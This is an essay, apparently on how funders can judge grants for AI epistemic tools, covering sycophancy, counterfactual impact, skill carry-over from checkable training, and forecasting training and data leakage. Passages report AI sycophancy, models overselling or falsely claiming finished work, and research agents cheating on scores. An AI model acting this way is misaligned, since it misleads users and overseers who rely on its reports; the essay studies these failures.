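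The tool that weighs conflicting studies could easily have this fault. Suppose a head teacher who likes the reading programme gets the earlier estimate of an 8-point gain, while a sceptical colleague gets the 2-point estimate from the same two trials. Both are pleased and renew their subscriptions. A company that trains on user ratings would then be training the tool to guess what each user already believes, and more commercial investment could make this worse.

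Coefficient Giving expects companies to deal with errors that drive customers away, such as invented court cases. It thinks many subtler errors and biases will survive because they don't make a product less viable. This distinction seems plausible. A lawyer who cites an invented case will probably find out from the judge, but the head teacher will never see the answer the sceptic received.

A researcher can test for sycophancy fairly easily by giving a model the same evidence from users with different stated opinions and comparing the replies. Sycophancy is very hard for a buyer to check, because the buyer doesn't see both replies, so a funder should always ask who would do the checking. Coefficient Giving wanted evaluators to publish their results on accessible websites and keep them up to date, in the hope that developers would compete to improve. This would work only if a bad score hurt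 the developer. If people like mild flattery, a company might well accept the bad score. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges a reasonably large literature on sycophancy, so an applicant should be able to say what the current tests miss.

For most tools, the funder compares the grantee's progress with slower progress elsewhere. But where incentives are adverse, as with sycophancy, the problem might get worse without the grant, and a project that only kept it at its present level would still have achieved something.

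### How a grant can cancel out

A project can meet its goals and still make little difference to what people end up using. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) examines how this happens. In the simplest case, companies have already taken the best opportunities, which leaves little room to speed anything up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a funder can choose applications that the market rewards poorly.

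Displacement is harder to notice. Suppose a foundation pays for a free forecasting service for city governments. A company planning a similar service sees the free competitor coming and drops its plans. The cities get one service, as they would have anyway, so the grant's effect is the difference between the two versions plus whatever the company does instead. When the grant ends, the field may return to where it would have been. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that this can take time (they give a year or two as an illustration) and that the temporary lead may be valuable. Mantic raised its second round of funding about thirteen months after announcing its first, which suggests that investors in forecasting can react in about a year.

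Automation can also make funded work trivial to repeat. A team might spend a year on software that an AI system could later write in a day. To reduce this risk, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes.

Finally, new AI systems can make a project irrelevant, either because the project doesn't work with them or because they work well without it. Deep learning did this to earlier translation software. The tools most at risk depend on scaffolding, which is software that divides a task into steps and feeds them to a particular model. Forethought recommends aiming for gains over a shorter period, which are easier to predict, or producing something more general, such as a high-quality dataset.

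These replies show that a grant can make a difference, but an applicant still has to show that a particular one will. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think acceleration is worth paying for if it comes at a crucial time, even if the lead soon disappears, or if the lead lasts reasonably long because early progress helps produce more. An applicant should be able to say which of these applies, in terms specific enough for a funder to examine, such as "before the treaty negotiations next spring" rather than "as soon as possible".

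They also suggest using grants to demonstrate that an application is valuable, since companies may then invest in it. If a grantee's prototype persuades a company to start a year earlier, the grant deserves credit for that year even if the company's product replaces the prototype. But companies have to learn something new from the demonstration. In 2024 they might have learned something from a prototype that showed AI could forecast elections. They would learn very little from it after the 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which AI systems took the top two places. Governments may still need to see that an AI forecaster can help with their particular decisions.

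### Finnveden's test of durability

Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, expected many easy improvements in AI's epistemic abilities to stop mattering within a couple of years. He proposed two guidelines for finding work that lasts.

The first is to use computation instead of human knowledge. It comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on knowledge experts have built in. A forecaster that follows fixed steps, such as always checking how often similar events have happened and then reading the news, would probably fail this test. Finnveden expects later systems to decide for themselves when such a step is useful. A method that turns more computing power into more training data would pass, because it improves as computing gets cheaper.

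The other guideline is to avoid building what others will build better. Finnveden would avoid working on long-running AI agents, agents that can use software made for people, and ways of training models on artificial data. All of these would greatly improve epistemic tools, but AI companies already have huge incentives to work on them.

He gave two examples of projects that he thought met both guidelines. One was to run experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking down a question, help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to check. This has no obvious buyer. The other was to generate large quantities of forecasting data, for instance by having AI systems write questions and later look up the answers. Lightning Rod Labs now sells a similar product. A grant in 2024 could still have made such data available sooner, but anyone proposing the same project today would have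 to explain what the commercial version lacks. Because an application can pass the test one year and fail it two years later, a funder should repeat the test before renewing a grant.

The test also counts against a modest version of the tool that weighs studies. Finnveden thinks automating highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining randomised trials of medical treatments, is too narrow to speed up strategic work much. But he was judging it by its effect on high-stakes decisions about AI. A foundation that mainly wanted schools to choose better reading programmes could reasonably disagree.

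Finnveden's advice partly conflicts with the suggestion to aim for short-term gains. A tool for next spring's negotiations can be useful even if a better one replaces it in the autumn, but it would probably fail the durability test. It makes sense to apply the test strictly to projects without a deadline and more loosely to those with one. Finnveden acknowledges that even short-lived projects have some value, because the people who work on them may learn to improve later models faster.

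### Doing the subtraction

The last two steps of the procedure turn all this into a number of months. Suppose a grantee could build either a general forecaster or a tool that answers questions about catastrophic risks and publishes its forecasts, and would finish either one on the same date. A funder might estimate the probabilities below, which are invented. The funder assumes either tool would be useful for three years, so if no equivalent appears in that time, the lead counts as 36 months.

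| When an equivalent arrives without the grant | General forecaster | Public forecaster for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months after the grantee's tool | 80% | 30% |
| 12 months after | 15% | 30% |
| Not within 3 years | 5% | 40% |
| Average lead | 6 months | about 19 months |

The average lead for the general forecaster is (0.80 × 3) + (0.15 × 12) + (0.05 × 36) = 6 months. If the grantee has a 50% chance of finishing, the expected lead halves to 3 months for the general forecaster and about 9.5 months for the other. An equivalent that arrives before the grantee's tool counts as a lead of zero.

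For the public forecaster, more than three-quarters of the average comes from the chance that nobody builds an equivalent. Moving ten percentage points from the top row to "not within 3 years" would add 3.3 months to either average. A funder should therefore put more effort into asking whether anyone would ever build the tool than into deciding between three months and five. Talking to a company that could build it would help. If the company says it has considered the idea and found no customers, the funder should raise the chance in the third row. If it says the feature is coming in the next release, the grant is probably unnecessary, though companies sometimes announce products that never appear.

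Estimates of arrival dates can easily be too late. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals suggested that leading models might match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, before 2030. In September 2026, AI systems beat the human contestants in a forecasting tournament. At least one of those systems was a specialised forecaster, while the call referred to general models without special training for forecasting, and one tournament is limited evidence. Still, a funder who had expected no strong AI forecaster until 2029 would have overestimated a grantee's lead by years.

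A commercial forecaster that costs too much for a city government, or whose reasoning is secret, is only a partial substitute for a free and open one. The funder could therefore count part of the grant's benefit as continuing after the commercial product arrives. But applicants can nearly always find some difference between their tool and a rival's, so the funder should ask whether the intended users would notice it.

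### What automated research would leave scarce

The dates in such a table could all be earlier if AI systems take over much of research and development. According to Forethought, the main limit on epistemic tools around 2024 was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 the models were good enough for many useful tools, so the main limit was increasingly the effort people put into building them. If AI systems can supply that effort, the limits are likely to shift to computing power, ground truth and trust. Forethought thinks the basic argument holds even if AI only makes human researchers much faster.

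Automated researchers should improve easily checked tools the most, since they can try many versions and keep the ones that score well. Forethought expects forecasting to improve this way without serious problems over ground truth. The expected lead from a grant for a profitable forecasting tool would therefore shrink towards zero. An unprofitable one might still go unbuilt unless somebody wants it enough to pay for the computing. But it would become cheaper to build, which gives a foundation a reason to hold some money back and fund it later. Forethought warns against waiting until everything is trivially cheap, since the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot.

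Ground truth would remain scarce. Human judgement can make up for the shortage, but it accounts for more of a project's cost as the other work gets cheaper. Suppose a tool for weighing studies costs $900,000 in engineering and $100,000 in expert ratings. If automation cuts the engineering to $10,000, the experts' share of the cost rises from 10% to about 91%. The experts would also take as long as before to read the studies. Forethought therefore recommends collecting some data in advance, such as people's judgements of what wise decisions look like or recordings of researchers' internal discussions. Having more AI labour later may not speed up this collection much, so it is a better candidate for an early grant than software.

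Trust would also be scarce. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others use, so an early but mediocre product could become hard to displace. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and says commercial incentives could reinforce it, since a company's tool may recommend itself over its rivals. Its main example is tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of. If computing power became the main requirement, other organisations could build a convincing imitation just as easily. Forethought proposes supporting open systems that outsiders can audit.

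It also favours getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle. A foundation that did this could entrench a poor tool of its own. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first in any case, and that it might be bad if people who worry about lock-in left that advantage to others. This argument also depends on what would happen without the grant, and it is convincing only if the funder has good reason to think its tool is better than the one that would otherwise come first. Scores can provide that reason for a forecaster but not for a strategic adviser. For an adviser, the funder also has to consider how much ordinary commercial models will improve at strategy anyway, which depends on whether the skills they learn from coding, mathematics and other checkable work carry over to it.

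## Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement and synthesis?

If commercial training in mathematics and code also makes models better at weighing evidence or advising on strategy, a foundation may get better epistemic tools without paying for them. This effect, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another, is called carry-over.

An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose experts could score the strategic adviser out of 100. It scores 40 today and becomes useful at 60. Commercial training raises scores on checkable tasks by 20 points a year, and a carry-over of 30% means that the adviser gains 6 points for every 20. A grant for direct work on the adviser would add another 10 points a year. The grant's lead in years is then

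lead = 20 ÷ (yearly gain from carry-over) − 20 ÷ (yearly gain from carry-over + 10)

| Carry-over | Adviser's yearly gain without the grant | Useful without the grant after | Useful with the grant after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 points | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 6 points | 40 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 5% | 1 point | 20 years | 22 months | about 18 years |

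If carry-over is strong, commercial training produces good judgement as a by-product and the grant adds little. If it is weak, the adviser falls further behind the checkable tools, and only direct work will improve the adviser soon. But the bottom row probably overstates the benefit of direct work, because the grantee would also struggle to tell which attempts had succeeded. If the grant added only 1 point a year, the adviser would still take ten years to become useful.

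At intermediate levels of carry-over, a funder might do better to support research on increasing it. Suppose a project found training methods that raised carry-over from 30% to 50%. The adviser would gain 10 points a year instead of 6, a smaller improvement than direct work would bring. But if commercial progress on checkable tasks doubled, the project's contribution would double too, without another grant, and other hard-to-check tools might also benefit. Such a project could compare mixtures of training tasks, or test whether skill at medium-range forecasts extends to long-range ones.

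### What experiments on small models found

Researchers have trained small open models on one subject and tested them on others. They have mostly found that skill carries over between mathematics and code, but their results conflict on how much it carries over to other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, obtained one of the more encouraging results. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a text predictor not yet trained to be an assistant, on the same mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning for one copy and trained two others to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

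The reinforcement-learning copy's average score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 in mathematics, from 30 to about 51 on four tests of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine), and from 45.7 to 53.2 on tests of skills such as conversation and following instructions. The imitators also improved at reasoning, but their averages on the last group of tests fell to 21.1 and 29.0. Training on the same problems could therefore help or harm a model's other skills, depending on the training method.

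Huan and colleagues summarise carry-over in an index:

transferability index = (average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

The reinforcement-learning copy scored 79.6 on the index for other reasoning and 29.3 for the conversation and instruction tests. Two tests on which the original model did very badly account for much of both figures. Training raised the planning score from 10.7 to 65.4 and the score on a conversation test from 10.0 to 28.2. Without those two tests, the index would be only about 15 for other reasoning and 5 for conversation and instruction. The imitators scored even higher on planning, at about 69, so the original model may mainly have needed to learn how to answer that kind of question.

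In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning to the versions from before that training. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on others. Results varied widely, with one coding model gaining 30 points on coding and losing 23 elsewhere.

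Because the 18 models' training differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small reasoning model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that need broad knowledge. No copy improved significantly on the other two subjects combined. The mathematics copy got better at code, but it and the code copy both got worse at the knowledge questions, which included law, finance and medicine.

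That is discouraging for the tool that weighs conflicting studies, since Hu and colleagues cite evaluating conflicting evidence as an example of the less structured reasoning these questions can require. But some of their scores are hard to interpret. On a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, one finance model scored 1.3%, and the model it started from scored 3.3%. Guessing would score far higher, so the test was probably measuring whether the models answered in the expected form. The result also varied with the model. Mathematics training raised Llama-3.2-3B's scores on other subjects by 1.4 points.

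The two teams may disagree partly because they started from different kinds of model. Huan's team used one that had not yet been trained as an assistant, while Hu's mostly used models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or reason. Early training can bring out abilities a model already has, but only once. Companies' current models have already been through that stage, so further training in mathematics may carry over less than Huan's results suggest.

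In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared how much a model improves at one kind of task when trained on it directly and when trained on another kind. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics with an automatic answer checker and others on open-ended conversation with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). The conversation scores below are the percentage of comparisons in which a language model acting as judge preferred the copy's answer to a reference model's.

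| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, with a reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 45% of direct training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. These are large effects, but direct training still adds a lot. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The half-and-half mixture kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and most of the gain in conversation. It is a small example of the work on connections that intermediate carry-over would favour.

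Conversation training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model never saw the correct answers. This fits the idea that both kinds of training partly bring out abilities the model already had. Yin and colleagues found that the model made fewer reasoning errors, so it had learned more than how to format its answers.

Even so, a judge's preference is a poor measure of whether advice is right. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the copies in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge. Direct training may still have taught the model to please judges. The same problem remains when the judges are people, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), where readers preferred a model directly trained on creative writing to the original 70.5% of the time.

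None of these teams trained a model on forecasting. The closest evidence is about calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate program that estimates how likely an AI agent's answer is to be right. After training on seven sets of questions, the program had an average error of 0.118 on an unfamiliar set of tasks, compared with 0.142 for the better of two versions trained directly on those tasks. The training carried over best between tasks that call for similar thinking. But the program doesn't improve the agent's answers.

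Commercial models also seem to be getting less overconfident. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were, if anything, underconfident on a test that included web searches. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave itself a 25% chance of being right when it was right 75% of the time. The comparison can't show whether training on checkable tasks caused the change. A funder who expects better forecasters to become better strategic advisers is therefore relying mostly on analogy. Training a model on resolved forecasts and then testing its judgement elsewhere would be a useful experiment to fund.

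### What happened when agents did research

Two studies from summer 2026 gave AI agents whole research projects. Both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The original authors then graded its paper.

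The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

Poor research judgement was the main reason. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

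The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but mixed the most damaging ones in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. A tool that weighs conflicting studies could fail in the same way if it listed every weakness in a trial but couldn't tell which one mattered.

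Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents measurable targets in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to train small models to stop ten undesirable behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes, received scores on several benchmarks, and posted the results for the others to build on.

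The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

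The comparison favoured the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers had one attempt. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck raised its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

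Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. The same model can do well on research with a clear score and badly on research without one, but these results don't show that the missing score caused the failure, because the studies also differed in other ways. Chen's agents worked in teams with purpose-built software, and had to improve on an untrained model or a first-draft human idea. Kirgis's agents had to meet the standard of a leading conference, and their judges knew that the papers were written by an AI and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. With only two papers, the result could also depend on the questions chosen. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

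The contrast also doesn't measure how well training carries over, because neither team varied how Opus 4.8 was trained. A score can help an agent both during training and while it works. Chen's agents could try many methods and keep the best, while Kirgis's agents had only conflicting reviews to go by. Kirgis's agents might have failed for lack of feedback even if their earlier training had carried over well. In that case, giving an agent a better evaluator to consult would help without any change to its training.

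Chen and colleagues found that when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not extend to other tests of the same problem. A developer may therefore benefit more from several different measures of the same quality than from one very precise measure.

### Overselling and partial progress

Training may also teach habits that do harm on hard-to-check tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't. On conceptual and writing tasks, they sometimes barely seem to try. He thinks the appearance of their work is improving faster than its quality, especially where checking is hard.

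This is one expert's experience, and he presents it as such. It comes mainly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to work alone on very difficult projects, and he gives no failure rates. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied differed in that they dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

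Greenblatt suspects the cause is training in which graders reward hard-to-check work for looking complete. If so, a model could carry over useful skills and bad habits together. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. He doubts commercial incentives alone will solve the harder-to-measure cases.

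He also thinks AI safety researchers invest too little, or did until recently, in making AI better at "extremely hard-to-check, conceptually loaded work". This supports direct funding, but he considers it hard to improve such work without simply making AI more capable in general, so he would still put more effort into the risk of AI systems that secretly work against their developers.

Greenblatt is more optimistic that skills carry over. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said that the carry-over from mathematics training looks "pretty good", and that he expects training on AI research tasks to carry over fairly well too. He thinks AI systems can already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, although mediocre researchers aren't much help. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that AI has proved impressive individual results in mathematics but has not produced a major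 new theory. Greenblatt replied that small new ideas and great theories lie on a continuum, and that AI is moving along it.

If he is right, people could easily miss the improvement. Someone who asks each new model for a research plan and finds every plan too poor to use may conclude that nothing has changed, even if each plan was better than the last.

In an informal test, a researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment in which two AI players argue over what a picture shows. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed. But the researcher also counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met, and by that measure the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that an automatic checker could not have told them apart, so the task itself might have looked impossible to check.

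The test is a good reason to record partial progress, but its task was mostly code and had a known solution. Nobody could write an equally reliable list of 14 requirements for a treaty strategy. The possibility of hidden progress is also not evidence of it, and a funder could use that possibility to excuse any project that had produced nothing useful.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

A funder who wants to know how far hard-to-check skills lag behind others needs someone to score those skills. The scores can be too high if the model is oversold, while a simple verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can hide real improvement.

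Expert review helps less than one might hope. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI reviewers, in Greenblatt's experience, sometimes believe misleading reports that an agent has succeeded, occasionally even after he has told them which kind of cheating to look for.

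*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the possibility that automated research on making AI safe might contain serious mistakes that people and other AI systems both miss, leaving them wrongly confident. If the same happened with a strategic adviser, its scores would look fine and the gap would seem to have closed. A small measured gap is therefore weaker evidence on these tasks than it would be in mathematics.

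This also limits what we can learn from the carry-over experiments. Every test that Huan's team used has answers that can be scored, and Yin's team relied on judges' preferences. Their precise figures are for tasks that are much easier to check than advice on a treaty. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that some skill carries over to summarising and everyday advice, and to treat carry-over to strategic judgement as unknown. A funder should therefore check whether a proposal for a strategic adviser looks worthwhile both if carry-over is high and if it is low.

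A foundation could also pay for research to narrow the uncertainty. For the tool that weighs studies, a research team could take an open model and train one copy on mathematics and code and another directly on weighing evidence. The original and both copies would assess the same sets of conflicting trials, and specialists would score the answers without knowing which version produced them. They would give partial credit using a list of criteria agreed in advance, such as whether the answer mentions that the largest trial was badly run.

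Suppose the original model scored 50, the copy trained on mathematics and code 56, and the directly trained copy 70. Training on checkable tasks would then have produced a 6-point gain, or 30% of the 20-point gain from direct training. The team should include some cases in which a later, better trial settled the question, because specialists can be swayed by confident prose too. If the specialists disagreed too much to rank the three versions, the foundation would have good reason to fund a better way of judging the answers before funding a better tool.

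## How to get a training signal from outcomes that arrive late

Training a forecasting model takes thousands of scored forecasts, and developers don't want to wait a month or more for each one. They avoid the delay by asking the model about events that have already happened but aren't in its training data. This has produced good short-range forecasters. It helps much less with questions about 2050, where a grant is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done.

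### The Brier score

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the forecaster gives the parliamentary bill an 80% chance of passing. If the bill passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

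The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who reports p will score, on average,

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The first is zero only when p equals q, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't discourage either one, because it scores 51% and 99% the same.

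But the average score can hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but guesses on the toss-ups averages 0.125. One with some skill on the toss-ups but no special knowledge of the rare events averages about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. A foundation that worries about catastrophes might well prefer the first forecaster, so it should ask for separate scores on rare events.

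### Training on news the model hasn't seen

Anything that happens after a model's training data ends is in the future as far as the model is concerned. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used this fact to turn 248,321 news articles into 52,183 training questions automatically. Their method has five steps:

1. Generate. A language model reads an article and writes up to three questions that the article answers, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.
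2. Filter. A second model discards unclear questions, keeps the best one from each article and removes hints.
3. Forecast. The model in training reads the question, sometimes with extracts from articles at least a month older than the outcome, and gives an answer with a probability.
4. Resolve. A checker compares the answer with the one in the original article.
5. Score and update. The score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

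The filter in step 2 is essential because more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

Chandak and colleagues also had to change the reward. When they used a version of the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions, because a correct answer given with low confidence earned almost nothing. They reduced this to about 4% by adding a bonus for correct answers.

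Step 5 has a less obvious problem. For forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as the usual comparison formula does, encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's attempts all lie close to 80%. Their scores differ about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division cuts the weight of the failures to a quarter. The true odds are 4 to 1, but the model learns as if they were 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. This follows from a formula for the distortion derived in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

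*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

Their best model learned from 10,000 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

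| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| The trained model (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

The trained model was still well behind the market, but in a simulation it made $52 on $433 of bets, almost entirely on questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. Three of the five researchers worked for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data. A follow-up paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), reports that similar training improved a larger model's Brier score by 27%.

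Both of Turtel's teams gave the model its evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well, and asked it about each event on several dates. A single outcome could then score several forecasts, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training tasks. The model's score on new questions improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than the ones in the table and not comparable with them.)

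Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles to find out where the improvement came from. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Articles chosen by the trained model improved a reader's score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so the model had mainly got better at turning evidence into probabilities. A tool that weighs conflicting studies needs a similar skill. But the trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of its advantage may have come from general changes, such as avoiding extreme probabilities.

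Some evidence suggests that these habits carry over. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice also improved their model's calibration on factual and scientific exam questions. Those questions have known answers, so the result is only weak evidence about strategic judgement.

### How the future leaks into the past

Past-casting lets a researcher test a new method in an afternoon instead of waiting a year. The difficulty is making sure the model has no information about the past events in the test.

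The model may have learned the outcome in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the test data can't remove it. The knowledge cutoff dates that developers publish are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit that month. It is safer to use only events after the model's release, as Ye and colleagues did.

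Even researchers who look for memory in a model can find it hard to detect. A model that reads a central bank's statements from 2021 may seem to infer that inflation will rise when it actually remembers the rise from its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds that a single year contains too few mixed outcomes to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

Search engines are another source of leaks, because websites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel prize announced that October. Search rankings can leak too. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the years before the pandemic gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. Chandak's and Ye's teams used fixed archives of news articles instead of live search.

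Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been settled, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

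Questions written from news reports have a related fault. One collection of them included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the questions in that collection correctly.

Small leaks matter because the claimed leads are small. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a past-casting test, against 0.111 for superforecasters, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. A leak that revealed the answers to 3% of the questions could lower an average of 0.111 by 0.003, which is the whole lead. The developers did look for leaks, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to check very confident, correct forecasts for signs of foreknowledge, such as the past tense.

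A more ambitious solution is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model and tests it and similar models for knowledge of events after their cutoffs, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A lack of such knowledge is reassuring only if the model does well on events before its cutoff, since a weak model may do poorly on both.

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests training on all available text in chronological order, which would produce a series of models with different cutoffs. A developer would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, so someone should first run small trials to see whether it makes the model worse. Going back a century would require a lot of artificial text, because too little real text survives, and the models that wrote it would have to keep information about the present out of it. The small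 trials are fairly cheap and other researchers could use the results, so they are a good example of neglected forecasting infrastructure that a grant could fund.

### Where AI forecasters stand

Questions about events that haven't happened yet can't leak their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually asks such questions, some taken from prediction markets and others generated from data such as share prices. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

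AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked higher than the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on today's questions. It plans a new round for autumn 2026.

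On market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had convincingly beaten that price. The superforecasters hadn't either. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the price, but copying would be no use on a question without a market. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much a forecaster adds to the crowd's estimate.

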